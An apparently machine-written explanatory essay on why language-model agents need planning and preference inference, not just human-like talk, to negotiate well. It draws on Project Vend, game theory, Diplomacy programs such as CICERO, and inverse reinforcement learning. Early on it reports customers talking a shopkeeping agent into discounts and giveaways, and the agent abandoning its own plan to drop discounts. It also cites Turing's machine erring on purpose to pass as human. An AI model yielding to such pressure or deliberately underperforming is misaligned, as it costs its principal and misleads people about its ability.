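# What AI agents need beyond human-like conversation to read intentions and bargain

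## Background: conversation, preferences and games

In a negotiation, parties with partly different interests look for an arrangement that each prefers to having none. Examples include wage talks, treaty talks, haggling over a used car, and merging into traffic, which drivers negotiate without words. Companies now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for some negotiations. A language model that acts over many steps, for instance by sending messages and making or accepting offers, is called a language model agent, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. These agents converse well but can still bargain badly.

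In *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial by the AI company Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs, an agent based on the language model Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. One customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. The agent missed the sale, replying that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. Customers persuaded it over the office chat to give them discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25 per cent staff discount, since 99 per cent of the customers were staff. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

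The agent's replies were courteous and on topic, and none would look odd in a transcript, but it lost money. In the second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), newer models with better tools set more sensible prices, but staff could still exploit their eagerness to please. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful left them making decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also reports poor bargaining in a simulated market, where every model tested leaned heavily towards the first proposal it received. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the cases illustrate a kind of failure but are weak evidence of how common it is in newer systems.

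### What the imitation game tests

The idea of judging a machine by its conversation goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its first version, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

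Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. This is imitation, which means producing what a person would probably say or do in a situation. Today's systems learn to do this from records of human behaviour. In the imitation game, a wrong answer can be more useful than a correct one because it can help the machine pass as human. One of Turing's specimen questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the specimen answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621. The correct sum is 105721. He later remarks that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. In bargaining, an agent that makes such a mistake when adding up the value of an offer costs its principal money, even if the mistake looks human.

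The two activities also differ in how success is measured. In the imitation game, it depends on what the interrogator believes. The players may brag about their charms or their strength, and the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. A negotiation ends with or without a deal, and the principal can compare the result with what was available. A machine that haggled exactly like a mediocre human would do very well in the imitation game but get mediocre results for its principal.

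Turing considered a related objection, that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the game for that reason. He called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game satisfactorily. That seems a fair reply if the aim is to show that some machine can think, but it does not show how well the machine bargains. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, would instead count an artificial system as intelligent to the degree that it contributes constructively to what people are doing together, and he treats back-and-forth dialogue as perhaps secondary.

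### How a language model is trained

Developers train a language model in stages, and the stages have different targets. In the first stage the model processes an enormous quantity of text, which Chater describes as something close to the entire contents of the World Wide Web. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that the token that really did come next receives a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises the sum over all positions *t* of

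−log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the model gave it in view of everything before. Suppose the text reads "my final offer is" and the next token is "ninety". If the model gave "ninety" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 (using natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.5 it falls to 0.69. Whether ninety was a good offer does not enter into the calculation. The model comes to predict what people wrote after words like these. It picks up a good deal about haggling on the way, since people have written down a lot of haggling.

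After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually then train it on example conversations, which is still imitation, and finally on rewards. In this last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Turing had described the same principle for what he called a child-machine, in which events become more likely to recur if they lead to a reward signal and less likely if they lead to a punishment signal. He also noted that a pupil taught only in this way can receive no more information than the rewards and punishments carry, so the teacher needs another channel as well. Learning from text first gives a language model such a channel.

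The source of the score matters a great deal for an agent meant to bargain. Often people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores. This trains the first model to produce answers people like. The score can also come from a result that a program can check, such as whether code runs or how much a sale brought in. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) applies checkable rewards to an agent that sells to several buyers, and Anthropic suggested rewarding sound business decisions as a possible long-term remedy for its shopkeeper. Current systems therefore learn from both imitation and reward, so separate evidence is needed to show how well an agent can negotiate from imitation alone.

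### Four capacities

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, set out what an agent needs in order to reach mutually beneficial arrangements with others. They name four capacities:

- **Understanding** is taking adequate account of the consequences of actions, of how others will behave, and of the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour.
- **Communication** is sharing information with others. It requires common ground, meaning background knowledge that both sides presume, and it gets harder when the parties have reasons to deceive each other.
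- **Commitment** is the ability to make promises and threats believable. In one of their traffic examples, a driver will let another car into the lane only if that car commits to moving on across it and not staying there.
- **Institutions** are the conventions, norms and formal rules that make the other capacities easier to exercise, from driving on one side of the road to courts that enforce contracts.

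Inferring what another party wants is part of understanding, specifically the parts that Dafoe and colleagues label behaviour, preferences and recursive beliefs (beliefs about other people's beliefs). Evaluating an offer also takes understanding, since it means predicting what will follow from accepting. But the agent must also know what the person it represents (its principal) wants, and Dafoe and colleagues mostly set this aside. They call the relation between a human principal and a machine a "vertical" problem and leave it to research on AI alignment. They take each agent's preferences as given so that they can concentrate on "horizontal" problems between several principals. An agent that bargains for somebody faces both kinds of problem.

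Negotiating draws on a wider range of capacities. Dafoe and colleagues discuss it under communication between parties with conflicting interests. They place the rules and platforms for bargaining under institutions, and promises and threats under commitment. An agent can be strong in one of these capacities and weak in another. The shopkeeper agent seems to have failed to evaluate an offer in the Irn-Bru exchange, because the customer had stated the price and the agent had evidently understood the request.

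A year later, Dafoe and five other researchers argued in *Nature* that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). They made this prediction before the present generation of language models.

### Preferences, beliefs and intentions

The phrase "what somebody wants" can blur the difference between a preference and an intention, which matters in bargaining. Suppose a driver suddenly cuts across several lanes of a motorway towards an exit. She would rather get home early than late, which is a preference because it ranks outcomes. She thinks this is the last exit that leads home, which is a belief about how things are. Her intention, or what she means to bring about by this action, is to reach the exit lane within the next few hundred metres.

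Each of these can change while another stays the same. If a passenger tells her that the next exit is just as quick, she will probably give up the intention but still prefer to get home early. The driver behind her sees only the swerve, which would look much the same if she were dodging something on the road. He needs to work out her intention quickly. A colleague who is thinking of sharing the daily drive with her has more need to know her preferences. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and to predict their behavior from these.

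### A bargain as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a utility for each player in every outcome. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that player's own preferences. A strategy is usually a full plan that covers whatever the other players may do, although in the smallest games it is a single choice.

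Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle. She would rather keep it than take less than $80, and the one interested buyer would rather go without than pay more than $100. Each can hold firm or give way. If both give way they settle at $90. If only the buyer gives way the price is $95, and if only the seller does it is $85. If both hold firm there is no sale. Counting each ten dollars of gain as one unit of utility, with the seller's number first, the game looks like this:

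| | Buyer gives way | Buyer holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller gives way** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Seller holds firm** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Dafoe and colleagues give these numbers for Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Both parties here have a reservation value of zero, which means a party does better with any deal it values above zero than with no deal.

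A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Suppose the seller holds firm and the buyer gives way. The buyer gets 0.5 and would get 0 by holding firm too, while the seller gets 1.5 and would get 1 by giving way. Neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse, in which the buyer holds firm and the seller gives way at $85, is also an equilibrium. Settling at $90 is not, because either party could gain another 0.5 by holding firm while the other gives way.

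A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other deal makes one party better off without making another worse off. The sales at $85, $90 and $95 are all efficient, because moving from one price to another always leaves one party worse off. Only the failed sale is inefficient. Choosing among the three prices therefore requires a further principle, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Here the solution is $90, since 1 × 1 is more than 0.5 × 1.5.

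An equilibrium can also be inefficient. Suppose each party tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hold firm. Against such an opponent, giving way yields 0.75 on average (half of 1 plus half of 0.5), and so does holding firm (half of 1.5 plus half of 0). Neither party can do better by changing strategy, so this is a third equilibrium. But the sale falls through one time in four, and each party averages 0.75, less than the 1 they would each get from a sale at $90.

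If each 0.5 in the table is changed to −0.5, the game becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma. A party who gives way alone now ends up worse off than with no deal, and holding firm is better whatever the other side does. In the only equilibrium, both hold firm and get nothing, although both would prefer to give way together. Talk alone doesn't remove the temptation to hold firm, so the parties need some way to bind themselves to an agreement.

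### Why bargaining has mixed motives

Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's utility raises everyone's, as when two friends compare calendars to find an evening when both are free. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain always means a loss for the other. Games with mixed motives fall between these two, with interests that agree in some respects and clash in others.

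Bargaining is a mixed-motive game because the parties' interests partly conflict and partly align. If a seller will accept no less than $80 and a buyer will pay no more than $100, every dollar the seller gains within that range is a dollar the buyer loses, but both want to avoid ending without a sale. When a negotiation covers several issues, such as price and delivery date, the parties often have a second common interest. They may care about these issues to different degrees, and both can then gain if each gives ground on what matters less to it.

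Pure conflict is uncommon, though chess and poker are famous examples of it. If we consider only how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, and the great majority contain some common interest. With a third player, there is nearly always a pair who could gain by working together, even if only against the third. Yet Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

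One reason is that two-player games of pure conflict are much easier to solve. Computers can find an equilibrium efficiently, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is sure of a certain minimum however the opponent plays. If there are several equilibria, it does not matter which one each player has in mind. In the bicycle sale, both players can follow equilibrium strategies and still fail to trade, because the seller can hold firm as she does in the equilibrium at $95 while the buyer holds firm as he does in the equilibrium at $85. Unlike a chess program, which can play superbly without knowing anything about its opponent, a seller deciding whether to hold out for $95 needs some idea of what this buyer wants and is likely to do.

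## What copying human behaviour can and cannot provide

Records of human haggling supply some of that knowledge, since a model trained on enough of them can predict that a buyer who opens at $70 will probably come up. The argument that imitation is not enough runs as follows:

1. An imitator does what people typically do in a situation, and this includes their typical mistakes.
2. How good a move is depends on how the other parties answer it.
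3. The other parties answer differently once they notice a pattern in the agent's moves.
4. So an agent that is to bargain well has to evaluate its possible moves, as well as knowing which of them are usual.

### Testing the argument

Copying human behaviour removes errors that individuals make alone but keeps the ones they share. If most sellers in the records cut their price too early, an imitator will too. Copying also adds new errors wherever the human move came out of a calculation that the imitator doesn't carry out. Maia is a family of chess programs that learned only to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest versions seem to play better than the people they copy. Weak players make different mistakes from one another, so a program that picks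 the most popular move avoids many of them. But the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 seems to play below their level in everything except very fast games, where people have little time to think ahead. In Go, imitators trained on the games of top experts had reached only a middling expert level.

The value of a move depends on how the other party answers, as it did in the bicycle sale. Imitation partly accounts for this, because the people in the records were also dealing with people, and their habits are already adjusted to the answers people tend to give. It works less well when the other party or the agent's own situation is unusual. For example, a seller who must have the money by Friday shouldn't bargain like the average seller.

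People can adapt more to an agent they deal with repeatedly, because a single anonymous deal contains no pattern to notice. An agent that serves the same customers every day is therefore more exposed, and the staff who kept getting discounts from Anthropic's shopkeeper agent had evidently noticed a pattern. In ordinary cases, a good imitator would probably toughen up after a few bad deals, since the people in the records it copies adapted too. But few human sellers have had thousands of customers probing the same weakness at once, so the records contain few examples of that situation for an imitator to copy.

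### Prediction, reward and communication

A stronger reply is that prediction, done well enough, already includes evaluation, because working out someone's goal and what would serve it helps to predict their next move. Jacob and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They added to the Maia chess programs a search that tries out possible continuations and estimates who would be winning after each. The search made the programs stronger and better at predicting people's moves. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for players rated around 1100. In Go, it rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. These gains are small but well outside the margin of error, and the larger gain for stronger chess players fits the idea that better players plan further ahead.

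The same figures also count against the reply. Each Maia program had learned from roughly ten million games, yet a short search still added something that prediction alone had not provided. A larger network might close the gap, but someone would still have to direct its knowledge of people's goals towards finding the best move.

The other reply is that current language models are not pure imitators, since developers also train them on rewards. This is correct, so the argument does not show that language models cannot bargain. But developers still have to choose which reward to use and which partners the agent trains with, and a bad choice of partners can ruin an agent that learns from reward alone.

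Chater makes the more radical claim that language models "are not, indeed, attempting to communicate at all." For him, human communication consists in getting a message across to someone in a particular situation, and producing sequences of words, which is all that language models do, is secondary. His evidence comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one, and when asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Chater concludes that it was cutting, pasting and interpolating from texts. GPT-4 had just come out when his article went to press, and he thought his discussion would probably apply to it and to later models. He thinks more text would not help much, because no large body of data exists for waves, glances and pointing, and people cope with new communicative problems without any training data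 for them.

Chater's argument combines two questions, how well a system copes with unfamiliar material and what it is doing when it produces words. On the first, GPT-3 is poor evidence about its successors. General-purpose models have since negotiated through whole games of Diplomacy without special training, in positions where they could hardly have relied on pasting together old texts. Silly answers don't settle the second question. If attempting to communicate means choosing words for their effect on the listener, a model trained only to predict text does not do it. A model rewarded for what its messages achieve comes closer, because training has selected its messages by their effects. Chater's claim therefore best fits models trained only to imitate, and he does not give the evidence needed to apply it to later models.

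### Diplomacy: copying people and ignoring them

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players run the European powers on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players talk in private pairs, where no promise is binding, and then all reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit. Players can support each other's units, and much of their talk is about this. If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all seven squares. The scores add up to 100 per cent, so the average is about 14 per cent. In a version without messages, known as no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, players can signal only through their moves.

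From 2019, researchers used deep learning to build programs that copied human play in the silent version. These programs predicted human orders well but played badly. In one experiment, Jacob and colleagues drew the players of each game at random from eight programs, and their pure imitator averaged 7.9 per cent. Another program used the same human-trained network to list plausible orders, estimated the value of each combination, and searched for an equilibrium among them. It averaged 31.3 per cent. Both programs learned from human games, so most of the difference must come from evaluating the moves.

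*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used no human games. Its agent, DORA, started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. On each turn, it proposed candidate orders for every player, computed an approximate Nash equilibrium among them and played its part in that equilibrium. The results were used to train its estimates of how good a position was and which orders were worth considering. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA became superhuman. In the seven-player game, a single program based on human data did extremely poorly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six programs based on human data.

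A game with several equilibria can have several sets of conventions, each of which works among players who share it. DORA, trained by reward without human data, learned a different set from the one people use, so it played excellently with agents like itself but poorly with human-like players. This difference doesn't matter between two players in pure conflict, but a player who needs allies has to act in ways that potential allies can understand. Language is the clearest example, since two agents that invented one from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. Starting from human play and then training by self-play helped, but programs trained this way still drifted from human habits as training went on.

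### A penalty for departing from human play

Jacob and colleagues proposed a middle way, which they call piKL. It gives each player a modified utility:

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, the probability it gives to each possible move, and *u*(π) is the expected value of playing that way. τ is the human policy, learned by imitation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. It is the average, under π, of the logarithm of π/τ, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

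The policy that maximises this utility has a simple form. The probability of a move *a* is proportional to its human probability times a factor that grows with its value *Q*(*a*):

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A with probability 0.8 and move B with probability 0.2, but move A is worth 0 and move B is worth 1. Move A keeps its weight of 0.8 because exp(0) is 1. Move B's weight is 0.2 × exp(1/λ), and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of both weights.

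| λ | exp(1/λ) | Weight of the second move | Probability of the second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 0.221 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.544 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 10.9 | 0.93 |

At λ = 10 the agent is almost a pure imitator, and at 0.25 it nearly always takes the better move. The two moves become equally likely at λ of about 0.72. The case λ = 1 shows why a mixture can be best. Copying people exactly earns 0.2 on average, with no penalty. Always playing the better move earns 1 but has a penalty of 1.61, for a net of −0.61. The mixture in the table earns 0.40 with a penalty of 0.11, for a net of about 0.30, which is higher than either.

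In a real game, the values depend on what the other players do, and each player's policy depends on everyone else's. The program therefore computes each player's policy against the others, updates the values and repeats until the policies settle. With a λ of 0.1, the resulting Diplomacy program predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a λ of 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than the same kind of search without a penalty for departing from human habits, and it still predicted people better.

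Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built this method into self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their agent, Diplodocus, computes the equilibrium as if each player, including itself, could have any of several values of λ, from low to high. It then chooses its own orders using a low λ, so it assumes the others will play fairly like humans but gives itself more freedom to depart from human play.

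The researchers tested the programs in 200 silent games, each with one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent and came first and third by rating among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd. A program trained purely to exploit an imitator averaged 23 per cent and came sixth. The researchers think it did worse than Diplodocus partly because real people blunder less than the imitator it had trained against. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than the program that came sixth. Three experts also judged the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and a version as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

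Human-compatible play could still be unconventional. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a player named Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved early into one of Austria's home centres. Players in silent Diplomacy would often take that as an act of war, yet Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position.

### How CICERO joined planning to dialogue

In the full game a program also has to talk. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, built CICERO for this, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Their data came from 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included messages, nearly 13 million in all. During a turn CICERO works through these steps:

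1. An imitation model takes in the board and the conversation with another player, and gives a probability to each set of orders that people would issue in that situation.
2. A planning algorithm corrects these probabilities with piKL, raising those of orders that would serve the player well. It treats each partner separately, because the victim of a planned attack has not seen the messages in which two allies arranged it.
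3. CICERO picks the orders for itself that do best against these predictions. It applies a small penalty to orders that a person would be unlikely to give after the same conversation.
4. It also picks orders that it would like the partner to give. It considers only those that the partner is likely to choose, either because they benefit the partner or because the conversation points to them, and takes the one that is best for CICERO.
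5. A language model writes candidate messages to fit the two sets of orders, which the researchers together call an intent.
6. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, that contradict the intent or that would damage CICERO's position. For the last of these, the program recalculates how everyone would play after each candidate message.

CICERO recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan at the end of the turn. It also checks a message's consequences, selecting words by what they will lead the listener to do. This check is a limited version of what Chater finds missing in language models.

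The records contained only messages and moves, so the researchers had to label each message with an intent before they could train the language model to follow one. The orders that players gave are a poor guide to what a message meant, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained a separate model on exchanges that appeared truthful, and used it to label every message with the orders it implied. On a small test set, 97 per cent of the labels matched the content of the message, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

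Experts then rated messages written for 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| What the language model was given | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

All three versions had learned from the same human messages. By imitating them, they learned to write fluent English about Diplomacy, but more than a third of the messages generated from the conversation alone were inconsistent with the state of the board.

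In one example from the paper, the conversation changes CICERO's plan. CICERO, playing France, has offered to end its fighting with England. If England agrees to withdraw, CICERO predicts a retreat with 85 per cent probability and pulls its own fleet back. If England refuses to trust it, CICERO predicts an attack with about 90 per cent probability and keeps its armies on the coast. In a third version, England agrees on condition that France vacates two provinces. CICERO's planning rejects that move as too dangerous, so it pulls back only the fleet. An agent that simply went along with friendly messages might vacate both provinces.

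### CICERO against people

CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. That put it in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The other players did not know they were facing a program, and none of their messages during the games suggested that they suspected it, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues think helped to hide CICERO's mistakes. They describe CICERO as largely honest, but note that it considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how talk affects a relationship over a whole game.

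An agent can score highly in a game with negotiation for reasons other than its negotiating. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much CICERO's messages contributed to its results. They first ran 180 games in which CICERO played all seven powers. In each game, three powers could send messages and the other four played in silence. The messages were either CICERO's normal ones, only those about moves, or random ones from old games. The best kind of message added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Playing France, an easy power, added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia. However, copies of the same program may already predict one another well enough to have little need for talk, so the 0.2 estimate may understate the effect of messages among people.

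Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran two dozen games between CICERO and people, who marked messages they thought were lies and players they thought were programs. CICERO won nearly every game, including games against top players. But people could reliably identify it, and its messages persuaded them less than messages from other people did. The researchers describe its talk as transactional, with little of the alliance building that strong human players do. The contrast with the 2022 study is partly due to method, since asking people to look for a machine makes them more likely to find one. Still, the most natural reading of both studies is that CICERO won through its planning, and that its language was good enough not to hinder it.

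### Diplomacy since 2025

CICERO needed a large collection of human games and a purpose-built planner. Later work has reduced the need for both. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to play equilibrium strategies in a version of Diplomacy without messages. The model reportedly outperforms CICERO in that version with 1.5 per cent of the data CICERO used, but the result does not measure negotiation.

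In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play the full game of Diplomacy with no special training. Much of their work was finding a way to describe the board in text. With that description, even a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a match. The larger models played best, and the smaller ones played adequately. This removes one reason to think a language model needs a separate planner to play at all, but it doesn't show that such models match CICERO or good human players, or that they rely purely on imitation.

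Diplomacy may not be the best place to look for negotiating skill. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) argues that the game is so complex that raw planning matters more than coordination between players, and it presents a simpler game of conquest instead. The CICERO results support that objection. One remedy is to play each match-up both with and without negotiation, as *SPIN-Bench* (2025) does. The choice of opponents matters too. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, play a variant set in ancient China. Given DORA's results, success among copies is not good evidence of success with people.

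The game also makes it easier than usual to tell what the other side wants. Every player wants supply centres, so a program can estimate from the board what a deal is worth to each of them. CICERO could work out which orders would benefit England without knowing anything about the person playing England. The bicycle seller has no such board and must find out the buyer's interests another way.

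## Inferring what other people want

The bicycle seller can learn about the buyer from what he does and says. If he rode past two bicycle shops to get to her, he probably finds the shops too expensive, and if he has asked twice whether the bicycle is still available, he probably wants it. Inferences like these require an assumption about how people's wishes affect what they do. Most methods assume that people tend to choose what is better for them, but not always.

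### Planning run backwards

A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people understand one another by running this process in reverse. They start from what somebody did and work out which goals would have made it a sensible thing to do. The forward step is a formula for noisy choice:

P(*a* | θ) = exp(β·*U*(*a*, θ)) / Σ exp(β·*U*(*a*′, θ))

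Here θ stands for the person's preferences, *U*(*a*, θ) is the utility of option *a* to someone with those preferences, and the sum runs over all the options available. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she hardly ever errs. Bayes' rule supplies the backward step:

P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) · P(θ)

After seeing a person make a choice, an agent's belief that the person has certain preferences is proportional to its earlier belief times the probability that someone with those preferences would make that choice.

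Suppose a traveller can take a cheap, slow train or an expensive, fast one. An agent thinks she is equally likely to care about price or speed. The cheap train is 2 units better for someone who cares about price, and 2 units worse for someone who cares about speed. With β = 1, a traveller who cares about price takes the cheap train with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and one who cares about speed takes it with probability 0.12. If she takes the cheap train, the agent's belief that she cares about price rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If she takes it again on her next trip, the belief rises to 0.98.

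The arithmetic is easier with odds. Each cheap trip multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, so two of them give odds of about 55 to 1. If she takes the fast train on the third trip, the odds fall by the same factor and the belief returns to 0.88. An agent that assumed people never err would be certain after the first trip and could not explain the third. At β = 0.25, two cheap trips raise the belief only to 0.73, because an erratic traveller's choices are weaker evidence of what she wants.

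The agent can also predict what she will do next by averaging over the two possibilities. After one cheap trip, the probability of another is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. Someone making an offer often needs only this kind of prediction.

The options people turn down are also evidence of what they want. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and asked them at various points which goal it was after. When the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, viewers thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. They inferred much less from the same path around an unbroken wall. Inverse planning predicted these judgments closely, including the effect of the gap. By the same reasoning, a buyer who pays for delivery when he could have collected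 the goods for free reveals more about what he wants than a buyer who had no alternative.

### The purpose of a single act

A person's intention can conflict with their usual preference, and the model in the train example doesn't represent intentions. For example, a café owner who orders coffee beans every month chooses the cheap, slow delivery five times in a row, then pays extra for next-day delivery in the sixth month. With the same numbers as before, the supplier's agent still believes with probability above 0.999 that she cares about price. The model treats the sixth order as a slip that a price-minded customer makes 12 per cent of the time, so the agent might ask whether she meant to choose the cheaper delivery.

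In fact, a street festival starts on Saturday, and she intends to have enough beans for it. The agent is right about her lasting preference and should expect her to choose slow delivery again next month. But it has misread this order and overlooked a chance of a better deal for both sides, because this week she would pay considerably more for a guaranteed delivery date.

Baker and colleagues draw the same distinction. In their general scheme, preferences hold across situations, while a person forms new goals in each one. They did not build the whole scheme, but they compared several assumptions about goals. Their opening example is a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. If she has one fixed goal, the only explanation is that she pursues it erratically. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind, and if they can include errands on the way, she may have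 just posted a letter. In the first experiment, viewers judged the goals of a moving dot, and the model with changing goals matched their judgments best. The comparison rule used only the dot's latest movement, which corresponds to an agent that interprets each act separately and learns nothing lasting.

Goals can also concern other people. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases where one agent tries to help or hinder another. A negotiator faces a similar problem when a party rejects a reasonable proposal, since the party may want better terms or want the talks to fail.

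### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

In machine learning, inferring a person's utilities from their behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for rewards that would explain the behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on given rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that a large set of reward functions usually fits, even if the behaviour is perfect and the observer knows all of it. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because anything the person does is then optimal. Ng and Russell suggest preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

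Some of this ambiguity does little harm. Doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change her rankings. In the noisy-choice formula, only the product of β and utility matters, so a careful person with mild preferences behaves exactly like an erratic person with strong ones. An agent can still predict her next choice, but the ambiguity makes it harder to compare how much two people stand to gain. Other ambiguities disappear with more observation. The traveller might take the slow train because it is cheap or because it is quiet, and seeing whether the traveller still takes it when it is crowded would show which.

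*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. An observer therefore can't rule out any preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how people plan.

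The obvious reply is that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find some absurd ones among the simplest. Applied to a buyer who has just paid $90 for a bicycle, they would run like this:

- He wants nothing, and just behaves the way he does.
- He values each thing he does for its own sake, because it is what he does.
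- He detests everything he does, and always picks what he detests most.

The true explanation can also be reversed by replacing each of his preferences with its opposite and having the planner pursue the opposite of what he wants. In this version, he wanted to lose money and go without a bicycle, but his planner worked against both preferences, so neither happened. The behaviour is the same as in the true explanation, and the program is hardly any longer.

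How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments. For the reversal, they need to assume only that a minus sign is easy to write in the chosen language. They argue that people reject the reversed buyer because of assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that these did not come from watching behaviour.

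In practice, the trouble comes from ordinary mistakes that look like preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An agent that assumes people make only random mistakes would take an inflated bid as a sign that the person strongly wanted the item. Repetition makes this worse. A traveller might prefer fast trains but always book the first result on a website that lists the cheapest first. After five trips, the agent from the earlier example would give odds of 22,000 to 1 that she cares about price, because it treats the five bookings as independent evidence when they all come from one habit.

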